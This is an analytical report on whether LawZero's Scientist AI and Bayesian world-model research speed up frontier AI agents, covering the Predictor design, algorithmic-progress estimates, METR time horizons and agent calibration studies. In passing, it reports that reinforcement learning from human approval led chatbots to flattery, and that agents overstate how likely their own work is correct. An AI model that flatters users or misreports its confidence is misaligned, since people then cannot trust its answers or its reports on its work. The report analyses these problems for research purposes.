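# Does Bayesian World-Model Research Speed Up Frontier AI Agents?

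## Bayesian world models, frontier agents and the speedup in question

A Bayesian world model is a computer model that holds many explanations of its data, weights each one by its probability, and predicts by averaging over them. A frontier agent is a system that uses one of the most capable language models to carry out tasks over many steps, with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Some AI safety researchers want AI that makes predictions like a world model but does not act like an agent. The most prominent is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a system he calls Scientist AI.

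But agents also have to make predictions, at least to choose their next action, so research that aims at a safe alternative to agents might also make agents better. Its counterfactual speedup is the number of days by which it brings forward a given level of agent ability. One view is that the speedup is negligible, because agents improve through larger models and reinforcement learning. Another is that it is large enough to matter, because agents on long tasks lack good probability estimates and a grasp of cause and effect, both of which Bayesian research studies.

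### Probability, confidence and cause

Bayesian updating is a rule for how much to change one's beliefs given new evidence. Suppose a programmer's new code fails an automated test, either because the code has a bug or because the test is unreliable. From experience, the programmer gives the bug a probability of 0.8 and the unreliable test 0.2. These starting probabilities are the prior. The programmer then reruns the test without changing anything, and it passes. The chance of a pass is 0.1 if the code has a bug and 0.6 if the test is unreliable. To update, the programmer multiplies each prior probability by the corresponding chance of a pass, which gives 0.08 and 0.12, then divides each by the total (0.20) so that the results add up to 1. The probability of a bug falls to 0.4, and the probability of an unreliable test rises to 0.6.

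| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a pass | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Unreliable test | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The last column is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities after updating prior beliefs on the available data. A single pass has moved the odds from four to one in favor of the bug to three to two in favor of the test. To predict whether the next run will pass, the programmer keeps both explanations and averages over them, which gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40. Using only the likelier explanation would have given 0.60. This sum is easy with two explanations, but a model of the world at large has far too many to add up. In practice, the accuracy of its predictions therefore depends on how well a neural network can approximate the sum.

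That 0.40 combines two kinds of uncertainty. One is lack of knowledge, since the programmer does not know which explanation is true, though a dozen more runs would nearly settle it. The other is chance, since even someone who knew the test was unreliable could not say whether it would pass next time. Gathering more information reduces only the first kind, so an agent wastes effort if it keeps gathering when only chance remains.

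Calibration and discrimination are two measures of how good a system's stated confidence is. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. In a perfectly calibrated system, claims given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A system can have either without the other. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes. If the same model gave 99% to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one, it would be very overconfident, but a cut-off at 98% would catch every mistake. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor discrimination, because anyone with a record of which past answers were right can rescale the numbers, but rescaling can't separate right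 answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence.

Causal structure is knowledge of which things change when someone acts on something, as opposed to which things occur together. In a hypothetical company, half the code changes are risky and half are simple. Managers order a long review for 90% of the risky changes and 10% of the simple ones. Long reviews cut the share of changes with bugs from 30% to 20% among the risky ones and from 4% to 2% among the simple ones. Yet someone who only reads the records will find bugs in 18% of the changes that had a long review and in just under 7% of the others, and may well conclude that long reviews do harm. The bug rate would be 11% if the company ordered a long review for every change and 17% if it ordered none. In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, the 18% is P(bug | long review) and the 11% is P(bug | do(long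 review)). An agent deciding whether to order a long review needs the "do" probability because it measures the effect of ordering one.

### The Scientist AI design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical account of the design. The central component, the Predictor, returns the probability that a statement is true in a given context. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a sample answer of 0.05. Formally, the Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), which approximates the Bayesian posterior for y given x and the training data. An ordinary language model instead computes which words are likely to come next, so it can give a high probability to a falsehood that many people repeat.

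To keep the two apart, the design changes the text before training starts. It records only direct measurements, the results of executed computations and proven statements as facts. It records everything else as "someone claimed X", with the source, venue and date, so the record is true even when X is false. Whether X is true becomes a hidden variable. Whenever the data contain a claim that X, the system must include "X is true" among the candidate explanations of why somebody made it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of an internet that fills up with text saying the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text comes to repeat the claim, while one trained on the converted text learns more about the people who make it.

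A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might bear on a query, and the Predictor assigns each of them a probability. For a mathematical conjecture, the statements might be the steps of a proof sketch. The system samples several such sets and averages the results, which approximates averaging over every possible explanation but takes less computation. Bengio and colleagues compare a single pass through the Predictor to quick intuition, and the longer route through the Explainer to deliberate reasoning. The Explainer does not have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor checks its output.

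Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a designated harm. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether a certain recipe would yield a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working, but the guardrail puts the chance of harm from releasing that figure at 30%, so the system withholds it.

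The most distinctive part is a training rule that LawZero calls consequence invariance, under which training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. The rule is meant to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose can make the prediction come true by playing badly. Training fits the Predictor to a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens in the world after it gives an answer feeds back into that training run. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats each answer as an intervention rather than an observation, using queries of the form "what follows if the system outputs q?", so the design includes causal structure from the start.

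Bengio and colleagues use these ingredients to derive an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among Predictors of similar accuracy at the start of training, multiplied by the factor by which training might raise that share. They concede that neither the share nor the factor can be computed directly in practice. The theorem concerns safety and does not indicate how capable a Predictor would be.

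On capability, Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion of text must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. They require a training objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor equals the Bayesian posterior. They present no trained system, and they leave efficient approximation of the posterior and empirical validation to future work. They count it as a calibration failure when, for instance, the Predictor gives more than 95% probability to a statement that deserves less than 90% on the data, and they prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training goes on. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior, which is the hard part. They also acknowledge that the posterior itself can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

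The Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, which also matters for any comparison with agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that, in principle, the converted text keeps all the information an ordinary language model would learn from, but they say they have not verified this in practice. They suggest an intermediate experiment of fine-tuning an existing language model on converted text with the new objective.

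LawZero does not appear to have released a working Predictor since. Its research page lists three papers but no trained Predictor or code, though the list is incomplete because it omits the 2026 paper. The only experimental paper listed tests whether existing open models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, and does not build a Predictor. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components, and Canada and Germany have put in C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from 10 November 2026, describes the system as still under construction. Staff told Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that the immediate goal is a guardrail for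 other companies' models and that they have not settled on a final product. If LawZero's work has sped up agents so far, it has almost certainly done so through ideas, because there is no public Predictor for agent developers to build on.

Researchers outside LawZero have also worked on this approach. In 2022, Deleu and colleagues trained a neural network to sample possible causal diagrams in proportion to their posterior probability, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an early implementation. In 2024, Hu and colleagues applied a related method to language models. Commercial products can look similar. *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs that's 193x faster* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a model sold by TypeSafe AI that evaluates statements for use in software instead of chatting, but nothing in that description indicates that it is Bayesian.

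### How developers make a frontier agent

Developers start building a frontier agent by pretraining a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Much of the improvement from one generation to the next has come from scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Pretraining gives the network a great deal of knowledge, but the network is not yet good at completing tasks.

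The next step is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when its outcome earns a reward. In the version that produced chatbots, the reward depended on people's approval of an answer; LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) attributes flattery and worse behaviour to this step. The version that matters most for agents uses tasks with answers that a computer can check. As TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* explains, developers give the model mathematical puzzles or coding problems and reward the series of actions that leads to a solution. If double-checking a result or testing a guess makes success more likely, training tends to strengthen that habit without anyone having to specify that it is useful.

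The last ingredient is ordinary software around the model, which developers call a scaffold or harness. It passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results, stores notes, and starts the next step until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The legal software company Harvey, for example, made its Tenet model by taking an existing model with public weights, Kimi K3, training it further for long legal work, and improving the harness. After building an agent named Shippy, the research institute Ai2 concluded in July 2026 that reliability depended less on the model than on predictable tools, explicit guardrails, isolated infrastructure and realistic tests. This is only one project's experience, but it suggests that a better probability estimator could be of some use to an agent even if it weren't used in training.

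This recipe conflicts with Scientist AI because agents learn from the consequences of their actions, while the Predictor must never learn from the consequences of its predictions. A developer could not adopt LawZero's training rule for the whole system and still train agents in the usual way. The developer might use parts of the design, though, and Bengio and colleagues note that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agent.

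### What counts as a speedup

To define the counterfactual speedup, fix a level of ability, such as finishing half of a given set of week-long software tasks. Frontier agents reach that level on some date. In a history where nobody had done the Bayesian world-model research, but all else was the same, they would have reached it on another. The speedup is the later history's date minus the actual one:

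speedup = (date without the research) − (date with the research)

The result can be zero, or negative if the research drew talented people away from working on agents. It may also differ between levels of ability, since a method that helps with week-long tasks might not help with ten-minute ones.

A useful method may produce only a small speedup, because developers might have found an equivalent by themselves. The replacement lag is the time they would have taken to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method makes agents improve 10% faster and the replacement lag is 100 days. During those 100 days, the method adds ten days' worth of progress at the old rate. After that, developers would have the method or its equivalent with or without the original research, so the head start stays at about nine days at the new, faster rate. A much better method would give a bigger head start, but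 one unlikely to exceed the 100-day lag, because by then developers without the research would have an equivalent method and could follow the same path.

To apply the definition, we also have to decide whose research to subtract. The relevant comparison removes only the research that LawZero and like-minded groups do and leaves everyone else at work. Bayesian statistics is more than two centuries old, and companies that sell agents have their own reasons to care whether a model can detect its own errors. Removing all of that work too would make the speedup enormous but the question uninteresting.

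### The negligible claim and the material claim

The case for a negligible speedup, a few days at most, has these premises:

1. Frontier agents have improved mainly through scaling and reinforcement learning on language models.
2. The same methods will supply whatever calibration and causal knowledge agents need.
3. Little of Scientist AI carries over to agents, because its training rule excludes learning from consequences.
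4. Developers would soon find by themselves anything that does carry over.

The case for a material speedup, of weeks or more, needs these:

1. Agents fail at long-horizon tasks (tasks of many dependent steps, which would take a skilled person hours or days) largely because they act on misplaced confidence or mistake correlation for cause.
2. Bayesian world-model research yields methods that reduce those failures faster than scaling and reinforcement learning do.
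3. Developers can build the methods into agents at a reasonable cost.
4. Without the research, developers would have taken months or longer to find an equivalent.

The material claim depends on every one of its premises, and if any one fails, the speedup shrinks towards zero. The negligible claim is easier to support, because its second, third or fourth premise would be enough alone, if true without exception. Its defenders tend to lead with the first premise, which is the weakest, because scaling and reinforcement learning could account for nearly all past progress and still leave a gap that a different method would fill. A real weakness in agents' calibration would not establish the material claim either, because reinforcement learning might already be correcting it.

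The two sides disagree mostly about facts. They dispute how much of agents' progress has come from scaling and reinforcement learning, and whether that progress is slowing on long tasks. They also disagree about how often better-calibrated estimates would have prevented agents' failures on those tasks, and how often knowing what causes what would have done so. Another dispute is whether Bayesian methods can be built into an agent's training or the software around it and keep their advantage over what developers already use. The replacement lag is the hardest to observe because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, and it limits how large any speedup can be.

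## Finding out where agents' progress has come from

Public evidence mostly supports the first premise of the negligible claim, that agents' progress has come mainly from scaling and reinforcement learning. But better training data also contributed, and outsiders don't know which methods produced the fastest recent gains. It is much less clear that this history limits what a new method could add.

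### Computing power and how far it goes

Researchers who study AI progress usually separate how much computing power a developer uses for training from how efficiently the developer uses it. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the computing power by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a company trains its new model with four times the computing power of its last one, using better methods that get the same result from a third of the computing power. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so the new model should be as good as one trained by the old methods with 12 times the last model's computing power.

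One way to divide the credit is to compare logarithms, because the logarithms of two factors add up to the logarithm of their product. Here log 4 is 56% of log 12, and log 3, which represents efficiency, is 44%. If efficiency had risen tenfold instead of threefold, its share would have been 62%. The split therefore depends heavily on the efficiency figure, which nobody can observe directly.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much computing better methods had saved in pretraining. They fitted an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data and the passage of time. In their preferred version of the equation, better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

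Other estimates measure progress differently. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the price of reaching a given benchmark score, considers only open models to reduce the effect of competition between sellers, and divides out the falling price of hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any developer has needed to match a given level of ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates and gave his own guess, which also covers post-training.

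| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | About 3× |
| Ho's 2026 guess | All training | About 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catching up with a given level | 16× to 60× |

The first two figures agree less than they seem to, since one concerns training a model and the other running it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many benchmarks on a single scale and finds larger gains than earlier work did, though the results are broadly consistent. The estimates Ho reviewed range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Developers often keep their computing budgets secret, and models master most benchmarks too quickly to show a long trend. Ho also admits that one of his papers assumed all developers had equally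 good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

Estimates of the overall split vary as well. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a LessWrong forum post, lists three figures for the share of progress that came from software rather than computing power. An analysis of language models' scores on two standard collections of text gave 5–40%, Epoch AI's website gave 35%, and Ho informally suggested about 50%. By those figures, computing power accounted for at least half of the progress. If Ho's newer guess of tenfold a year is right, software may well have accounted for more than half.

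### A few designs and a lot of data

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that a few changes account for most of the gain from software. They trained small models with and without particular inventions and measured how much computing each one saved. The biggest saving came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If software's share of progress were large and came instead from a steady stream of unrelated inventions, the first premise would be weaker, because a Bayesian method might be the next one.

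The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with the size of the training run. In Ho's account of the results, it was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, which the study places near the frontier of 2024–25, gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Other inventions, such as a newer rule for adjusting the parameters, saved about the same proportion of computation at every size and added little to the total.

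If this is right, developers made much of their apparent progress in methods by spending more on a design from 2017. That is good evidence for the first premise, but it rests on a long extrapolation. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and at less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the figure for the frontier extends the trend by at least five powers of ten. It is somewhat reassuring that, for smaller runs typical of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's gain at about 77 times, close to the 60 times that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models.

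The experiments also leave out training data, which may matter more than any design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, seem to use fairly similar algorithms. Yet if efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved a millionfold between them. Drawing on an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, Ho thinks better data explains much of the difference. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text, and they write or generate material to teach models specific skills.

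They also train small models to imitate large ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated and needed 3% of the computing used to train the original. Ho doubts that data explains everything, since some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress.

Work on training data can be hard to classify as either scaling or a new idea. Adding more text of the same kind is scaling, but changing what the text contains, as LawZero would by converting ordinary text into attributed claims, is closer to a new method. This part of Scientist AI therefore resembles something that has worked before, though that doesn't show the conversion would make a model more capable.

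### How fast agents have improved

The best-known measure of agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. METR then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at each task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how long a task would take a skilled person new to the project, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

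METR once estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised estimates of January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three to four months, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR acknowledged that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

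METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

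The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Rapid progress is therefore not limited to software tasks that a computer can grade.

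Even so, some of the benchmark gains probably overstate progress in ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's original set have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. In OpenAI's data on its staff's work with AI, the length of task that models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

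### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the change in pace began with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and first appeared in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of ability. In the best fit for three of them, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists another analysis, by Ho and Arden Berg, which found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks.

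Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the most likely cause of agents' progress, but developers increased it within a few months of two other changes. Models began to write out their reasoning, and each answer took more inference compute, which is computing used while a model works rather than while it trains. Epoch AI treats the three changes as correlated and cannot cleanly separate them. They also depend on one another, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning well, and long reasoning takes inference compute. Removing any one would probably make the other two less useful, so there may be no single correct share of the progress to assign to each.

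We have some clues about their relative importance. According to analyses listed by Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training and used a smaller model. This shows that a developer could advance without a larger training run, though not without spending heavily on reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent gains probably don't depend on inference spending growing faster than developers can sustain.

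METR's results don't show how much tool use contributes to agents' progress, because METR gives every model a scaffold with tools and adjusts the scaffold to fix avoidable failures. A rising time horizon can therefore reflect a better model, a better scaffold, or both.

Still, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses fits the first premise well. Agents have improved fastest at code and mathematics, which a computer can check. They lag at tasks such as choosing a research direction, where reinforcement learning is harder to apply because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. If a general improvement in reasoning under uncertainty had driven progress, we would expect a smaller gap.

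Reinforcement learning may not keep improving agents at this rate. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of computing budgets. A developer that raises its share from 1% to 30% can spend thirty times as much on it without enlarging the budget, but can't repeat that increase. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, and a method that works differently becomes relatively more valuable. The November results that Newsroom America describes show continued exponential growth on some tasks, so this slowdown has not clearly begun.

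### The recent acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed look inside a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

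The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's cautions, that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

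Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as confident that Anthropic did not accelerate by expanding its training compute faster. METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff reported large gains in their own productivity, up to twelve times in informal polls, but METR considered these reports very weak evidence.

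Two critics doubt that AI assistance contributed so much. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and looks much the same, so it could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving there about a year later.

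Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a different explanation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, which also speeds up progress. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling the effective amount of research labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. After accounting for the extra computing, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

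nostalgebraist's reading would support the first premise most directly. METR's reading is surprisingly uninformative about it, because AI assistance speeds up the search for every kind of improvement. Knowing that AI did more of the research does not reveal what the research found. The gains could have come from more reinforcement learning, better data or a method that outsiders have never heard of. (Faster research also tends to shorten the replacement lag, whatever the method.)

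Anthropic has chosen not to fill this gap. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and give others a roadmap.

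Ho attributes software progress to data and a few changes to design and training, and none of it to Bayesian world models or methods for learning causal structure. If such a method had been as important as the transformer, word of it would probably have got out. But a company could easily keep a smaller contribution secret, such as one worth perhaps a tenth of a year's progress there. Bayesian contributions are also hard to recognize from developers' descriptions, because some common reinforcement learning objectives have a Bayesian interpretation even if developers don't describe them that way.

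### From past shares to the value of a new method

Even if Bayesian world-model research has contributed almost nothing to agents so far, more of it could still be valuable, because a method's share of past progress depends on how much developers have used it as well as on how well it works. At the start of 2024, the same accounting would have given reinforcement learning for reasoning little or no credit for agents' progress, yet it became the largest change of the next two years.

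That example was chosen with hindsight, however. Researchers propose many methods, and most never matter at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues tested inventions that were already successful enough to be worth testing, and even most of those added little. A method picked in advance will probably have a small effect, with a slight chance of a very large one. A lack of contribution so far should lower that chance for Bayesian methods, but not by much if developers have hardly tried them at scale.

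A small effect need not be negligible in days, either. If effective compute grew twelvefold in a year, as in the earlier example, a method that made training 10% more efficient would account for just under 4% of the year's progress and put its user about 14 days ahead (log 1.1 / log 12 × 365). A 2% gain would put its user about three days ahead. The negligible claim is true only if the speed-up is no more than a few days, so either the benefit must be very small or the replacement lag must be short. A one-off gain like this brings forward only the levels of ability that agents reach before developers would have found an equivalent method.

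The amount of computing needed to develop new methods is a better argument that the speedup is negligible. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances took a great deal of computing to develop and validate. Researchers could not simply prove them on small models and scale them up. If that holds for Bayesian methods, LawZero could publish a promising idea and still leave most of the computing to a frontier developer. The developer would have to choose that work over a larger reinforcement learning run with a more predictable return.

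The same finding makes it risky to dismiss a method that helps little in small experiments, because its advantage might grow with scale, as the transformer's did. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats algorithms whose advantage grows with scale as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much future algorithms will add.

The first premise is close to true as history, but it supports the claim that the speedup is negligible much better for some tasks than for others. On coding problems with automatic tests, reinforcement learning already works and improves as developers spend more on it, so a Bayesian method would have to beat it or add to it. On open-ended work, where no one can quickly check the result, reinforcement learning has a weaker record, and a method that helps an agent judge what is probably true would have less competition.

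## Checking whether poor calibration holds agents back

AI agents are overconfident, often severely, but correcting the confidence they report has so far made them only slightly more successful. They seem to gain more from signals that separate good actions from bad ones, and recent models have improved less at telling these apart than at calibration. Overconfidence therefore supports the material claim less than it appears to, because an agent can be badly calibrated without performing much worse.

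### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort an agent's predictions into groups with similar stated confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the actual success rate, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

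Here N is the total number of predictions and n_b is the number in group b. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better for both, but the Brier score also depends on discrimination. AUROC is a common measure of discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

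Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It gives 90% confidence to 60 of them and completes 36. It gives 70% confidence to the other 40 and completes 16. It is 30 percentage points too confident in both groups, so its ECE is 0.30. Rescaling fixes this by replacing 90% with 60% and 70% with 40%.

| Measure | Reported confidence | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |
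| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Rescaling makes the agent perfectly calibrated but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the tasks stay in the same order. The agent's predictions are still not very informative. For comparison, predicting 52%, its overall success rate, for every task would have produced a Brier score of 0.25.

An agent that uses confidence only to pick the best of several options would make the same choices after this rescaling. Rescaling helps when the agent compares its confidence with a cut-off, such as when deciding whether to stop, check its work or ask for help. Suppose each success earns $1 and each failure costs $1, so a task is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 50%. Going by its reported confidence, the agent attempts all 100 tasks and earns $4. After rescaling, which makes its calibration perfect, it attempts only the first 60 and earns $12, a gain of $8.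 With perfect discrimination, it would attempt only the 52 tasks it can do and earn $52, which is another $40.

### What catching errors is worth over 50 steps

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. If it notices half of its errors and repairs 80% of those, it repairs 40% of all its errors. This lowers the uncorrected error rate from 2% to 1.2% per step and raises the success rate to 0.988^50, or 55%. Halving the original error rate instead would raise the success rate to 0.99^50, or 61%. The longest task that the agent completes half the time grows from 34 steps to 57 with these repairs, or to 69 with half as many errors.

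Catching errors looks almost as good as halving them, but this calculation leaves out false alarms. Nearly all the steps are correct, so a check that flags just 10% of the correct ones produces about ten false alarms for every error it catches. Each false alarm costs time, and the agent may break something that was working. If it breaks a correct step with probability b whenever it reworks one, the uncorrected error rate per step becomes:

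0.02 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) + 0.98 × 0.10 × b

With b at 5%, the success rate is 43% instead of 55%. If b is above about 8%, the agent would do better not to check.

These results depend heavily on discrimination. A signal that flags half of the errors and only 10% of the correct steps has an AUROC of about 0.82, assuming its scores for right and wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.64 and the same false-alarm rate, the agent would catch only 22% of its errors. If b stayed at 5%, it would then complete 34% of its tasks, slightly fewer than with no checking. Better calibration would help the agent choose a sensible cut-off, but the agent could not use it to catch more errors with a weak signal at the same false-alarm rate.

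In practice, errors also tend to cluster. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 50 steps to complete tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. For the open model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of individual steps predicted that 14% of runs would stay free of errors over the full 50 steps, but 27% did. The same number of errors therefore spoils fewer runs than the multiplication implies, so a check has fewer runs to rescue.

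Repairs may also come too late. In 60% of runs, the Qwen agent got back to being as close to its goal as it was before its first error, but it completed the task in only 10%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent used to undo the error. An 80% repair rate is therefore realistic only if the agent notices its errors early and has plenty of steps left.

### How overconfident agents are

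*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software changes. A second copy of the same model, which could not run the tests, then reviewed each finished change and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
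| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Newer models have since replaced all three. Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01, but its discrimination remained close to chance.

Seeing the finished work did not help the reviewers either. Estimates made before the agent started had AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, separating successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished code did. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but did not raise it for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. With 100 tasks, none of these differences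 in AUROC is statistically reliable.

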